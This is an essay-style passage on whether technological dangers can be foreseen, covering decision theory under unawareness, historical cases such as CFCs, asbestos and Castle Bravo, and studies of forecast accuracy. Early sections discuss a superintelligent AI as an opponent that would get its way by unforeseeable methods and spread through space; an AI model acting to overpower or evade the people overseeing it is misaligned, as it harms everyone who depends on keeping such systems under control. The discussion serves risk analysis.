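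Predicting an agent's moves is also different from predicting the result. A weak chess player facing a master may have little idea which of thirty or so legal moves the master will choose next, but can be almost certain of losing. The Elo rating system estimates a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, as 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a master rated 800 points higher, this is 0.99.

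Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers knew only that it would try to win, not which move it would make on each turn.

He also quotes contributors to Arbital, an online reference work, who argue that as a program becomes more intelligent, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Predicting the outcome depends on knowing what the program is trying to do. For example, a spectator who doesn't know that the master has taken a bribe to lose will confidently predict the wrong result.

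The Arbital contributors think people can sometimes make useful predictions without knowing the goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity is for. Yampolskiy likewise expects sufficiently intelligent agents with different ultimate goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, much as people with very different ambitions usually want money.

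In a related reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior.

Bostrom also suggested that much more detailed predictions might be possible. People will create the superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit them. For each value, he defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. If only a few values are likely to prevail, many possible histories end in a few stable states. Similarly, someone who drops a marble into a bowl can predict that it will come to rest at the bottom without knowing how it will roll.

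Bostrom's examples are bold, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. His method also fails if the forecaster is wrong about its values or cannot work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy them. But a single reliable prediction would refute the claim that everything beyond the wall is unknowable, and physics supports some modest ones. For example, even an extremely intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, recommends using the laws of physics to rule out possible futures.

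The argument from superior intelligence is therefore strongest when applied to how a danger would come about. People may foresee that a more intelligent opponent will get its way, and even foresee what it wants, without knowing what methods it will use. They might not recognise those methods as dangerous even if they saw them.

Yampolskiy reports that some defenders of this view argue that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, even though both groups were human. But if both had the same kind of brain, the earlier group was at a disadvantage mainly because it knew less, which leads back to Popper's argument.

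### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The garrison of a tenth-century castle would not have assigned any probability, even a low one, to an air raid, because they did not know such a thing was possible.

To use ordinary probability, a forecaster lists the possible outcomes and divides a total probability of 1 among them. An outcome that isn't on the list has no probability, not even zero, because someone who gives an air raid a probability of zero has considered it and ruled it out.

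Learning more about the outcomes on the list doesn't solve this. Under the standard Bayesian rule, someone who learns that A is true changes their probability for B to P(A and B)/P(A), which requires them to already have both probabilities. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of a person wondering which foreign film a cinema will show tonight, who has considered French and German films, and thrillers and comedies. The person may then realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which divides each old possibility in two, or that the film could be a drama, which was missing from the list. The standard rule does not determine what they should believe in either case.

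One solution is to add "something else" to the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), base a theory of choice on such a catch-all outcome, which may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none. In their example, a patient must choose between an established medicine and a new one. Each may succeed, fail, or do something nobody has listed, such as cause an unknown side effect. The two medicines' results can combine in nine ways, and the patient can fully describe only four.

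A patient's choices can show whether they take the catch-all seriously. Suppose they would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but take the old one anyway. This would make no sense if they were considering only success and failure. Apparently they are allowing for an outcome they can't describe, and think the new medicine is more likely to cause it.

Bets can also measure the probability of the catch-all, because people can later tell whether something unlisted has happened. Karni and Vierø exclude bets that promise an unlisted outcome as a prize even if no such outcome turns up, since nobody could pay out on them.

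Suppose that a patient gives the new medicine a 60 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent chance of something else. Doctors then discover that it can damage the liver, which the patient had never considered. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the outcomes that were already on the list keep their relative probabilities, so success remains twice as likely as failure. "Something else" no longer includes liver damage, but its probability may fall, stay the same or rise, depending on whether the discovery makes the patient feel less ignorant or more. These figures are all consistent with the theory:

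| Outcome | Before the discovery | After, if less ignorant | After, if equally ignorant | After, if more ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Failure | 30% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Liver damage | not listed | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Something else | 10% | 4% | 10% | 20% |

Karni and Vierø give examples of both reactions. When explorers found unknown regions of the Earth, fewer were left to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but also made biologists feel that they knew less than they had thought.

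The theory does not determine how probable liver damage should be. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), which presents an earlier version without the catch-all, Karni and Vierø concede that they cannot predict the probabilities of newly discovered outcomes. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap, since it doesn't specify what probabilities people should have before they learn anything. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it gives little help to someone who has just discovered a danger and wants to know how likely it is.

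Steele and Stefánsson also deny that rational people must always keep the old ratios, and Joe Roussos, in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), cites counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. The film example suggests how the ratios could change. Suppose the person thinks a German film twice as likely as a French one, then realises that the cinema might show a drama, and knows that all its dramas are French. If they give drama a probability of 40 per cent and keep the old ratio for the rest, German films get 40 per cent and other French films get 20. The dramas bring the French total to 60 per cent, so a French film is now more likely than a German one.

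Karni and Vierø's own rule still holds in this case because it applies to fully specified outcomes. If a German thriller was twice as likely as a French one before, it still is. But people often think about dangers in broad categories, and learning of a new danger may change how likely they think the familiar ones are.

Philosophers also disagree about the catch-all. Many consider it defective and conclude that Bayesian theory needs amending. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the standard theory and argues that becoming more aware means becoming better at telling possibilities apart. On this view, the person at the cinema had already allowed for a drama as part of some vaguer possibility. If she is right, ordinary probability can cover outcomes that nobody has thought of, but only as part of a broader possibility. The castle's garrison could have assigned a probability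 to "some new form of attack", but not specifically to an air raid.

How much this matters for foresight depends on what people are unaware of. Karni and Vierø write that Columbus could not have included a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. But they classify the artificial nuclear chain reaction as a new way to produce familiar outcomes, because people already knew about electricity and explosions.

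They also describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Like the physicists before the discovery of fission, the doctors knew about the harm but not the mechanism, which in this case was the link between the bowls and yellow fever.

Some unawareness is easy to remedy. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss a simplified version of Australia's decision in the 1920s to release a moth that would eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Their imaginary conservationist never considers that the moth might become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other species introduced to control pests in Australia turned out badly. Another biologist could have warned the conservationist, so the limit in this case is practical.

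Steele and Stefánsson point out that early industrialists lacked the science to imagine that their factories might warm the whole planet. People later filled that gap, but Steele and Stefánsson think there may be others that humanity will never fill.

Nobody can give an example of such a gap, because describing it would fill it. The case for permanent unawareness therefore has to rest on a general argument. Popper's argument provides part of this, but it covers only outcomes that nobody can describe without a concept that does not exist yet. With other outcomes, somebody may still think of the danger before the technology arrives. People usually can't tell in advance which kind of outcome they face.

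People can still estimate roughly how much they are missing. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn what sorts of situation tend to surprise them, so they can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities without predicting which ones. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit that nobody has the science to predict the consequences of using it worldwide. It is reasonable to expect more surprises from it than from building another hydroelectric dam.

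Sometimes people can even put a number on this. Karni and Vierø mention the statistical problem of sampling species, in which a biologist wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species not yet recorded. A standard answer, which I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, is to divide the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If a biologist has caught 200 insects, and ten species have turned up only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 5 per cent. An investigator could use the same method to estimate how often aircraft accidents will have a completely new cause, without knowing what that cause will be.

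The method assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the next observation is a new technology. It also estimates how often surprises will happen, but not how bad they will be. Finally, it cannot estimate how many of Bostrom's black balls are in the urn. A civilization that draws one does not survive to record it, so any surviving civilization's record will contain no black balls, however many the urn holds.

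## Dangers foreseen and dangers missed

No invention has yet destroyed civilization, but many have killed people or damaged the world around them. Historians can find out who foresaw each danger, and whether that person foresaw its kind, its mechanism or its date. When nobody foresaw a danger, historians can ask whether someone who looked hard enough would have found it with the knowledge of the day, which would make the limit on foresight a practical one rather than one of principle.

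### Atomic weapons

H. G. Wells took the science in *The World Set Free* from Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked on radioactivity with Rutherford. Soddy explained in his popular books that radium gives off an enormous amount of energy, but too slowly for anyone to use. Wells imagined that somebody would learn to speed this up. In the novel, a scientist succeeds in 1933. During a world war in the 1950s, airmen drop atomic bombs over the sides of their aeroplanes. The bombs keep exploding for weeks and leave dangerous radiation behind.

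Wells was right about the radiation but wrong about how the bomb would explode, because a real atomic bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Szilard did think of the chain reaction in 1933, but Wells gave no reason for choosing that year, so the match was presumably a coincidence.

Szilard came much closer to the mechanism. He realised that if an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at every step. About eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. He didn't know which element would behave like this and at first suspected beryllium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and offered it to the British War Office, which saw no reason to keep it secret. In 1936 the Admiralty agreed to keep it secret. Szilard later said he had wanted secrecy because he had read Wells.

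Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was about the methods of his time. Physicists fired charged particles at atoms, but nearly all the particles missed the nucleus, and the process used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to rule out methods that nobody had tried. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, and nuclei do not repel neutrons because neutrons have no electric charge.

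What physicists knew in 1933 was therefore enough to suggest a bomb, but not to show that one would work. That took the discovery of fission, which could have come sooner. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of its nuclei without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but other scientists ignored her, and nobody identified fission until the end of 1938.

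People also missed one of the worst effects of nuclear war for decades after Hiroshima. Bostrom mentions that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far from the fighting. Atmospheric scientists worked this out only in the early 1980s, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. Yet Benjamin Franklin had suggested in the 1780s that volcanic haze might have caused a cold winter, so the basic idea was two centuries old.

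### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance to it in his Nobel lecture of December 1945. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the bacteria, so that they become resistant. Mr X then infects his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works.

Fleming had good evidence for this story. Bacteriologists could easily produce resistant bacteria in the laboratory by exposing bacteria to doses of penicillin too small to kill them. Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham, at Oxford, had reported in 1940 that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, a year before their colleagues first gave the drug to a seriously ill patient. Scientists had therefore foreseen the kind of danger, and identified one mechanism, before the drug was in general use.

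By the end of the 1940s, resistant staphylococci were common in hospitals. Fleming did not foresee that bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species, which Japanese researchers discovered around 1960. His advice to take a large enough dose does little to prevent such transfers.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) lists asbestos, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as products whose inventors meant well. He says that they, like the Castle Bravo test, involved dangers "latent in nature" that people did not understand well enough until too late. But he also writes that critics had little influence at the time, which suggests that some people did understand. Leaded petrol and CFCs are useful to compare because the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to invent both.

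In 1921 Midgley found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. Midgley took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, and in October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the compound. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would build up in cities so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the harm. He was right about the kind of danger, its mechanism and its slow pace. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996.

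Midgley's team developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic. Midgley introduced them at a meeting of chemists in 1930 by breathing in some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. This showed that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable, and poison and fire were the dangers people expected from a refrigerant. But CFCs are harmless in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, which also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere.

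Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in 1974 what happens to them there. Ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Losing ozone is dangerous because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland published their warning 44 years after Midgley's demonstration, when companies were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year. A year before the warning, James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

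A chemist in the 1930s who wondered where such a durable gas would end up might have suspected that it could damage the ozone layer. Physicists already knew about the layer, and in 1930 Sydney Chapman explained how sunlight produces it. Chemists had studied how chlorine breaks down ozone in the laboratory, but working out how much ozone would disappear required later measurements. Nobody seems to have asked where the gas would go, perhaps because a few leaking refrigerators did not look like much of a threat to the atmosphere.

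Molina and Rowland foresaw the kind of danger and much of the mechanism, but not where the damage would be worst or how quickly it would come. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Much of this loss depends on reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, which the earlier calculations had left out.

### Castle Bravo and X-rays

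The fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, another form of hydrogen. The tritium fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had discounted, but a fast enough neutron splits that as well:

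⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction produces tritium (³H) without using up the neutron, which can go on to hit another nucleus. The extra tritium fueled more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and the yield reached 15 megatons instead of 6 as a result. The fallout exposed about 665 people on nearby atolls to radiation.

Physicists could have discovered this danger with the knowledge of the day. They could already make neutrons of the right speed in accelerators, so they could have fired these at lithium-7 and measured the tritium. They had every concept they needed but left an assumption unchecked. They had been more careful about the worse possibility of igniting the atmosphere. Nielsen recalls that they checked this again in 1946 for thermonuclear explosions.

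X-rays provide better evidence of a limit in principle. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895 using a type of electrical tube that many laboratories already owned, so the technology was available as soon as the discovery was made. Doctors were X-raying patients within weeks, and during 1896 people began to report burns and hair loss. Clarence Dally, an assistant of Thomas Edison who had often exposed his hands to the rays, died of cancer in 1904.

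Nobody had the idea of X-rays before Röntgen discovered them, which is the kind of blindness that Popper's argument predicts. Looking harder would not have given people time to prepare, since any experiment that revealed the rays would also have shown how to make them. But the blindness ended with the discovery. Experiments on animals could then have revealed the burns within weeks, before doctors exposed large numbers of people.

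### Asbestos

The best-known study of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). Its chapter on asbestos begins in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Under a microscope, the dust particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. In 1906 a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

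In 1930 British government investigators found scarring of the lungs in about two-thirds of the long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale. New dust rules in 1931 covered only part of the industry. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that men who had worked at the factory for twenty years or more had about ten times the ordinary risk of lung cancer. The European Union agreed on a full ban on asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

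Deane had identified the kind of danger and a plausible mechanism, though she could not have described all the harm. Doctors did not firmly connect asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, until 1960. The disease often appears thirty or forty years after a person breathes in the fibres, sometimes after slight exposure. This delay made the full harm hard to measure, but the evidence of lung disease would have justified much stronger controls decades earlier.

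### Why people see dangers late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs illustrate the first half of the dilemma. In 1930 a ban would have inconvenienced a few refrigerator makers, but nobody knew of a reason for one. Asbestos illustrates the second half. The evidence of harm was strong by 1930, but by then builders, shipyards and railways were using asbestos widely, and many jobs depended on it.

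The first half of the dilemma resembles the unforeseeability claim, but it describes a difficulty that people can sometimes overcome. People foresaw the danger of leaded petrol, for example, while the technology was still easy to change. It had been on sale for only about two years when Henderson gave his warning. The makers suspended sales in 1925, then resumed them after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

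Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people can alter cheaply, and to introduce them slowly enough to learn from small mistakes. This works when the early harms are small and easy to notice, but not when the first accident is a catastrophe. It might have helped with lead, but it would have helped less with CFCs, which could have damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone measured the damage.

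Collingridge assumed that people would want to know about the harm, but scientists may have professional reasons not to look for it. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By this rule, a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people deserves serious study. But 999 times out of a thousand the disaster won't happen, and colleagues may well hold the warning against the scientist who gave it.

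In an earlier essay about cold fusion, Price called this sort of problem a "reputation trap". Scientists lose standing by taking certain subjects seriously, so few examine the evidence. Outsiders then take the lack of interest as a sign that there is nothing to find.

Price's main example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* is a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* dismissed warnings about existential risk from artificial intelligence as "fearmongering narratives". He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to reject the warnings with the certainty that so large a risk demands, though he does not try to settle whether the warnings are correct. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who find themselves disrespecting a messenger because they dislike the message should treat this as a danger sign.

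The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 illustrates what he means. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first. A NASA official then said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

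Boisjoly had foreseen the danger at every level, including the date, since he knew which launch would be too cold. NASA's managers later told the official inquiry that they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

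The engineers had designed the part and had data on it, and they still lost the argument. Someone who only wants to look for an unlikely danger has much less evidence and is probably taken less seriously.

Günther Anders thought that people can know about a danger and still fail to take it in. The Conversation explains that this "apocalypse blindness" comes partly from faith in progress. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), Anders also attributed it to people's new ability to make things whose effects they cannot imagine or feel. One bomb can cause a hundred thousand deaths, but nobody can picture and mourn them all as they would a single death. Newspaper readers in 1956 needed no better forecast of what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but they had difficulty responding to what they knew. The Conversation suggests that the visible effects of climate change have perhaps begun to cure this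 blindness.

Anders's explanation is hard to test, because people who ignore a danger may understand it and have other reasons for keeping quiet. The president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American asbestos company, seems to have understood the danger in 1935, when he wrote to a lawyer at a competitor that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be.

### How often technology forecasts come true

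These cases show that foresight is sometimes possible, but not how often it succeeds. A few researchers have tried to measure this by collecting old forecasts and checking them.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years about new technology and its effects with what happened later.

A more famous set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each expert rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come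 true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues looked for features that make a forecast more likely to succeed. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For instance, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

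Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later used the same rule in a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). He reviewed 769 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, drawn from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, and was able to check 435 of them.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether anyone in the world had built and tested each system, put it on sale, or brought it into service.

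| Study | Forecasts checked | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Less than half, including those still coming true |
| Albright | 100 innovations for the year 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Accuracy "quite high" |

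These figures are hard to compare because the researchers applied different rules. Kott and Perconti were lenient in giving partial credit and in counting a system however early it arrived. But they also removed cautious wording, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain claim that the technology would exist. Fye's rule is stricter for near-term forecasts, allowing an error of three years over a ten-year period and nine years over thirty. This may partly explain why Mullins found about the same success rate for forecasts of more than twenty years as for those of exactly ten.

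It is also hard to say whether 45 per cent is a good result because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were. But Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that each innovation had a serious supporter who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They described a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds from one to five up to five to one, or chances between about 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a chance above 83 per cent.

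Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on numerical data were best at getting the date right. Experts can apparently foresee a development without knowing when it will happen. Wise, however, found that specialists were no better than other people at predicting developments in their own field.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti report that in Albright's review about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright recommends looking for long-running trends in which a technology becomes more capable and cheaper. Computing has had such a trend, but many dangerous technologies may not have one.

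None of these researchers set out to measure how well people foresee dangers. Kott and Perconti even left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare. Mullins included well-known warnings such as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and resources, and the 1990 first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two of the three forecasts she checked from *The Limits to Growth* succeeded, as did four of the fifteen from the climate report. But she scored specific, dated predictions, and a scientist can be wrong about when a change will happen and still be right that it is dangerous.

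Wise's evidence is the most relevant because he scored predictions of technologies' effects, which include dangers, separately from predictions of the technologies themselves. He found the predictions of effects significantly less accurate. Being able to describe an invention's possible effects in advance therefore doesn't make people good at predicting which ones will occur. Effects also include benefits and social changes, so his result doesn't show how accurately people predict dangers alone.

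All five studies are also limited as measures of foresight. They started with a list of forecasts and counted how many came true, so they could not count anything that nobody predicted. Kahn and Wiener would have had a perfect score if all hundred of their innovations had arrived on time, even though their list left out the damage that CFCs were doing to the ozone layer. To find out how many dangers people miss, a researcher would have to start with a list of dangers and look for earlier warnings of each.

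### Remembered warnings

A list of famous warnings has the opposite fault, because people mostly remember the ones that came true. Swirski (2022), in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet*, compares this to firing a machine gun at a distant target and then pointing to the one bullet that hit it. In 1927 the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback correctly predicted that within twenty years aeroplanes would cross from New York to Paris in twelve hours. In the same article he also predicted an end to cancer and aeroplanes that would land on a single spot without a runway.

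Wells also got things wrong. In 1901 he wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink. Thirteen years later a German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning. In a 1932 story about a newspaper from 1971, he correctly predicted colour printing and lower birth rates, but wrongly predicted a thirteen-month calendar and the extinction of gorillas. Swirski notes that the story does not mention atomic fission, although Wells had written a novel about atomic bombs eighteen years earlier.

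But a critic can be as selective as an admirer and cite only the predictions that failed. Swirski, for example, quotes Wells's doubts about air transport from the 1901 book in which Wells also described armies fighting for command of the air.

A fair test would measure both the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous technologies that somebody flagged in advance, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe technologies that somebody also flagged. Suppose that ten out of a hundred new technologies turn out to be dangerous. A critic who condemns all hundred has a detection rate of 100 per cent, and later generations may remember the ten correct warnings as brilliant. But the false-alarm rate is also 100 per cent, so nobody could have used the warnings to tell which technologies to avoid. A critic who condemns eight technologies, six of them dangerous, detects fewer dangers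 but is much more useful.

Very broad warnings are also hard to get wrong. Swirski jokes that by the year 1,002,022 people will have explored the planets and continued to keep pets. In the 1950s the critic Lewis Mumford, whom The Conversation mentions, warned that unlimited technological expansion threatened both human life and nature. Nearly any later disaster could be taken to confirm such a warning. Henderson's warning was much easier to test because he named the poison, its source and how it would spread.

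False alarms are difficult to count, because a warning may fail to come true for several reasons. In 1950 Szilard described a hydrogen bomb with cobalt added to increase the fallout, and he calculated that a small number of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one, so Szilard's calculation remains untested. Governments acted on the warning about CFCs by agreeing in 1987 to restrict them, and the worst damage scientists had predicted never happened. Someone who checked only the outcome might wrongly count that warning as a false alarm.

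Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms for the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that writers had cited as false alarms and accepted only four, including the American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, when the expected epidemic never came. In most of the other cases, they judged that the danger was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or regulators had never acted on the alarm. Their method excludes warnings that people ignored, of which there may be a great many. The European Environment Agency published the work in support of precaution, and a critic of precaution might have classified some cases differently.

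Knowing how events turned out also distorts judgements about what people could have foreseen. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given only the events in the description. People who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than did people who had been told none.

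The same bias probably affects the claim that chemists could have discovered the threat to the ozone layer in the 1930s. The relevant facts stand out now because Molina and Rowland connected them. To a chemist in 1935, they were a few facts among thousands, and most ways of combining those thousands would have revealed nothing useful. Finding the danger in time would therefore have taken much more work than it appears to in retrospect. It was still not unforeseeable in principle, because more people asking more questions would have improved the odds.

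Swirski suggests that anyone who wants a reputation for foresight should publish precise predictions with dates. For dangers, this would mean listing which technologies they consider dangerous and which they consider safe. People in 2060 could calculate both rates from the list, as long as they counted every dangerous technology missing from it as a miss.

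## Mapping technologies before they are invented

A published list of dangerous and safe technologies is close to what Ćirković wants, but he would like it to cover every technology people could develop. He argues that we should look inside Bostrom's urn, find the black balls and leave them there, instead of drawing blindly.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković models his technology map on the "tech tree" of strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who wants a space programme can look up which inventions it requires, and trace these back as far as pottery. Ćirković thinks researchers could work out the tree for real technologies and mark the risks on each branch. Governments might then suppress the most dangerous branches, but he wants the map even if they don't.

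He finds a description of the finished map in *Lady of Mazes*, a 2005 novel by Karl Schroeder. Its characters live in communities that each keep to a chosen level of technology, so one tribe may cross-breed maize but not splice genes. A database of all human technologies makes this possible. When the heroine selects an invention, she also gets everything it requires, and another view of the database shows the politics that go with spears, bows or cannon.

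Bostrom's main safeguards, policing and global governance, take effect only once somebody has a dangerous technology. Ćirković would rather intervene earlier. He also fears that mass surveillance could turn into totalitarianism, which would embitter more people and make some of them want to destroy civilization.

He accuses Bostrom of treating invention as essentially random, which is only partly fair. Bostrom introduces the urn as "one way of looking at human creativity" and admits in a note that the metaphor has important limitations. He later describes the urn as tubular, because people must reach some technologies before others, and nobody expects to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. He also gives specific advice on which technologies to slow, saying that researchers should not work on biological weapons and should think twice before speeding up the development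 of DNA synthesis machines.

Bostrom and Ćirković disagree more about what a map would achieve. Bostrom calls risk assessment "weak and limited", because it reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it, and one cautious laboratory does little good if careless ones follow. Ćirković accepts that his map could count as risk assessment, so it too would reduce risk only if people acted on it.

His comparison with a car mechanic suggests that the map could be quite rough, since some of what a good mechanic knows is vague or intuitive. But mechanics learn from real cars, while mapmakers would need some way to learn about machines that don't exist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that nobody is really an expert on superintelligent machines, for the same reason that nobody in the eighteenth century was an expert on automobiles.

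### What physics can settle without a design

Ćirković's answer is exploratory engineering. Following a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, he defines it as working out which techniques fit known physics and could plausibly come within reach of human scientists. Nesov's *Exploratory Engineering* compares it to the early design stage of ordinary engineering, except that the design leads to an understanding of what people could make in future instead of a product.

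Sandberg, who was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the method in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). The exploratory engineer relies on well-understood physics, ignores the budget and adds a safety margin wherever the calculation is uncertain. Future engineers may find the resulting design ridiculous, but it only has to show that something like it could work.

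One of his examples is a study of a flight to the Moon, which the British Interplanetary Society produced in the late 1930s. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already published the most important equation in 1903. If a rocket has mass m₀ at the start and m₁ at the end, and expels its exhaust at speed v, the most that it can change its own speed is:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

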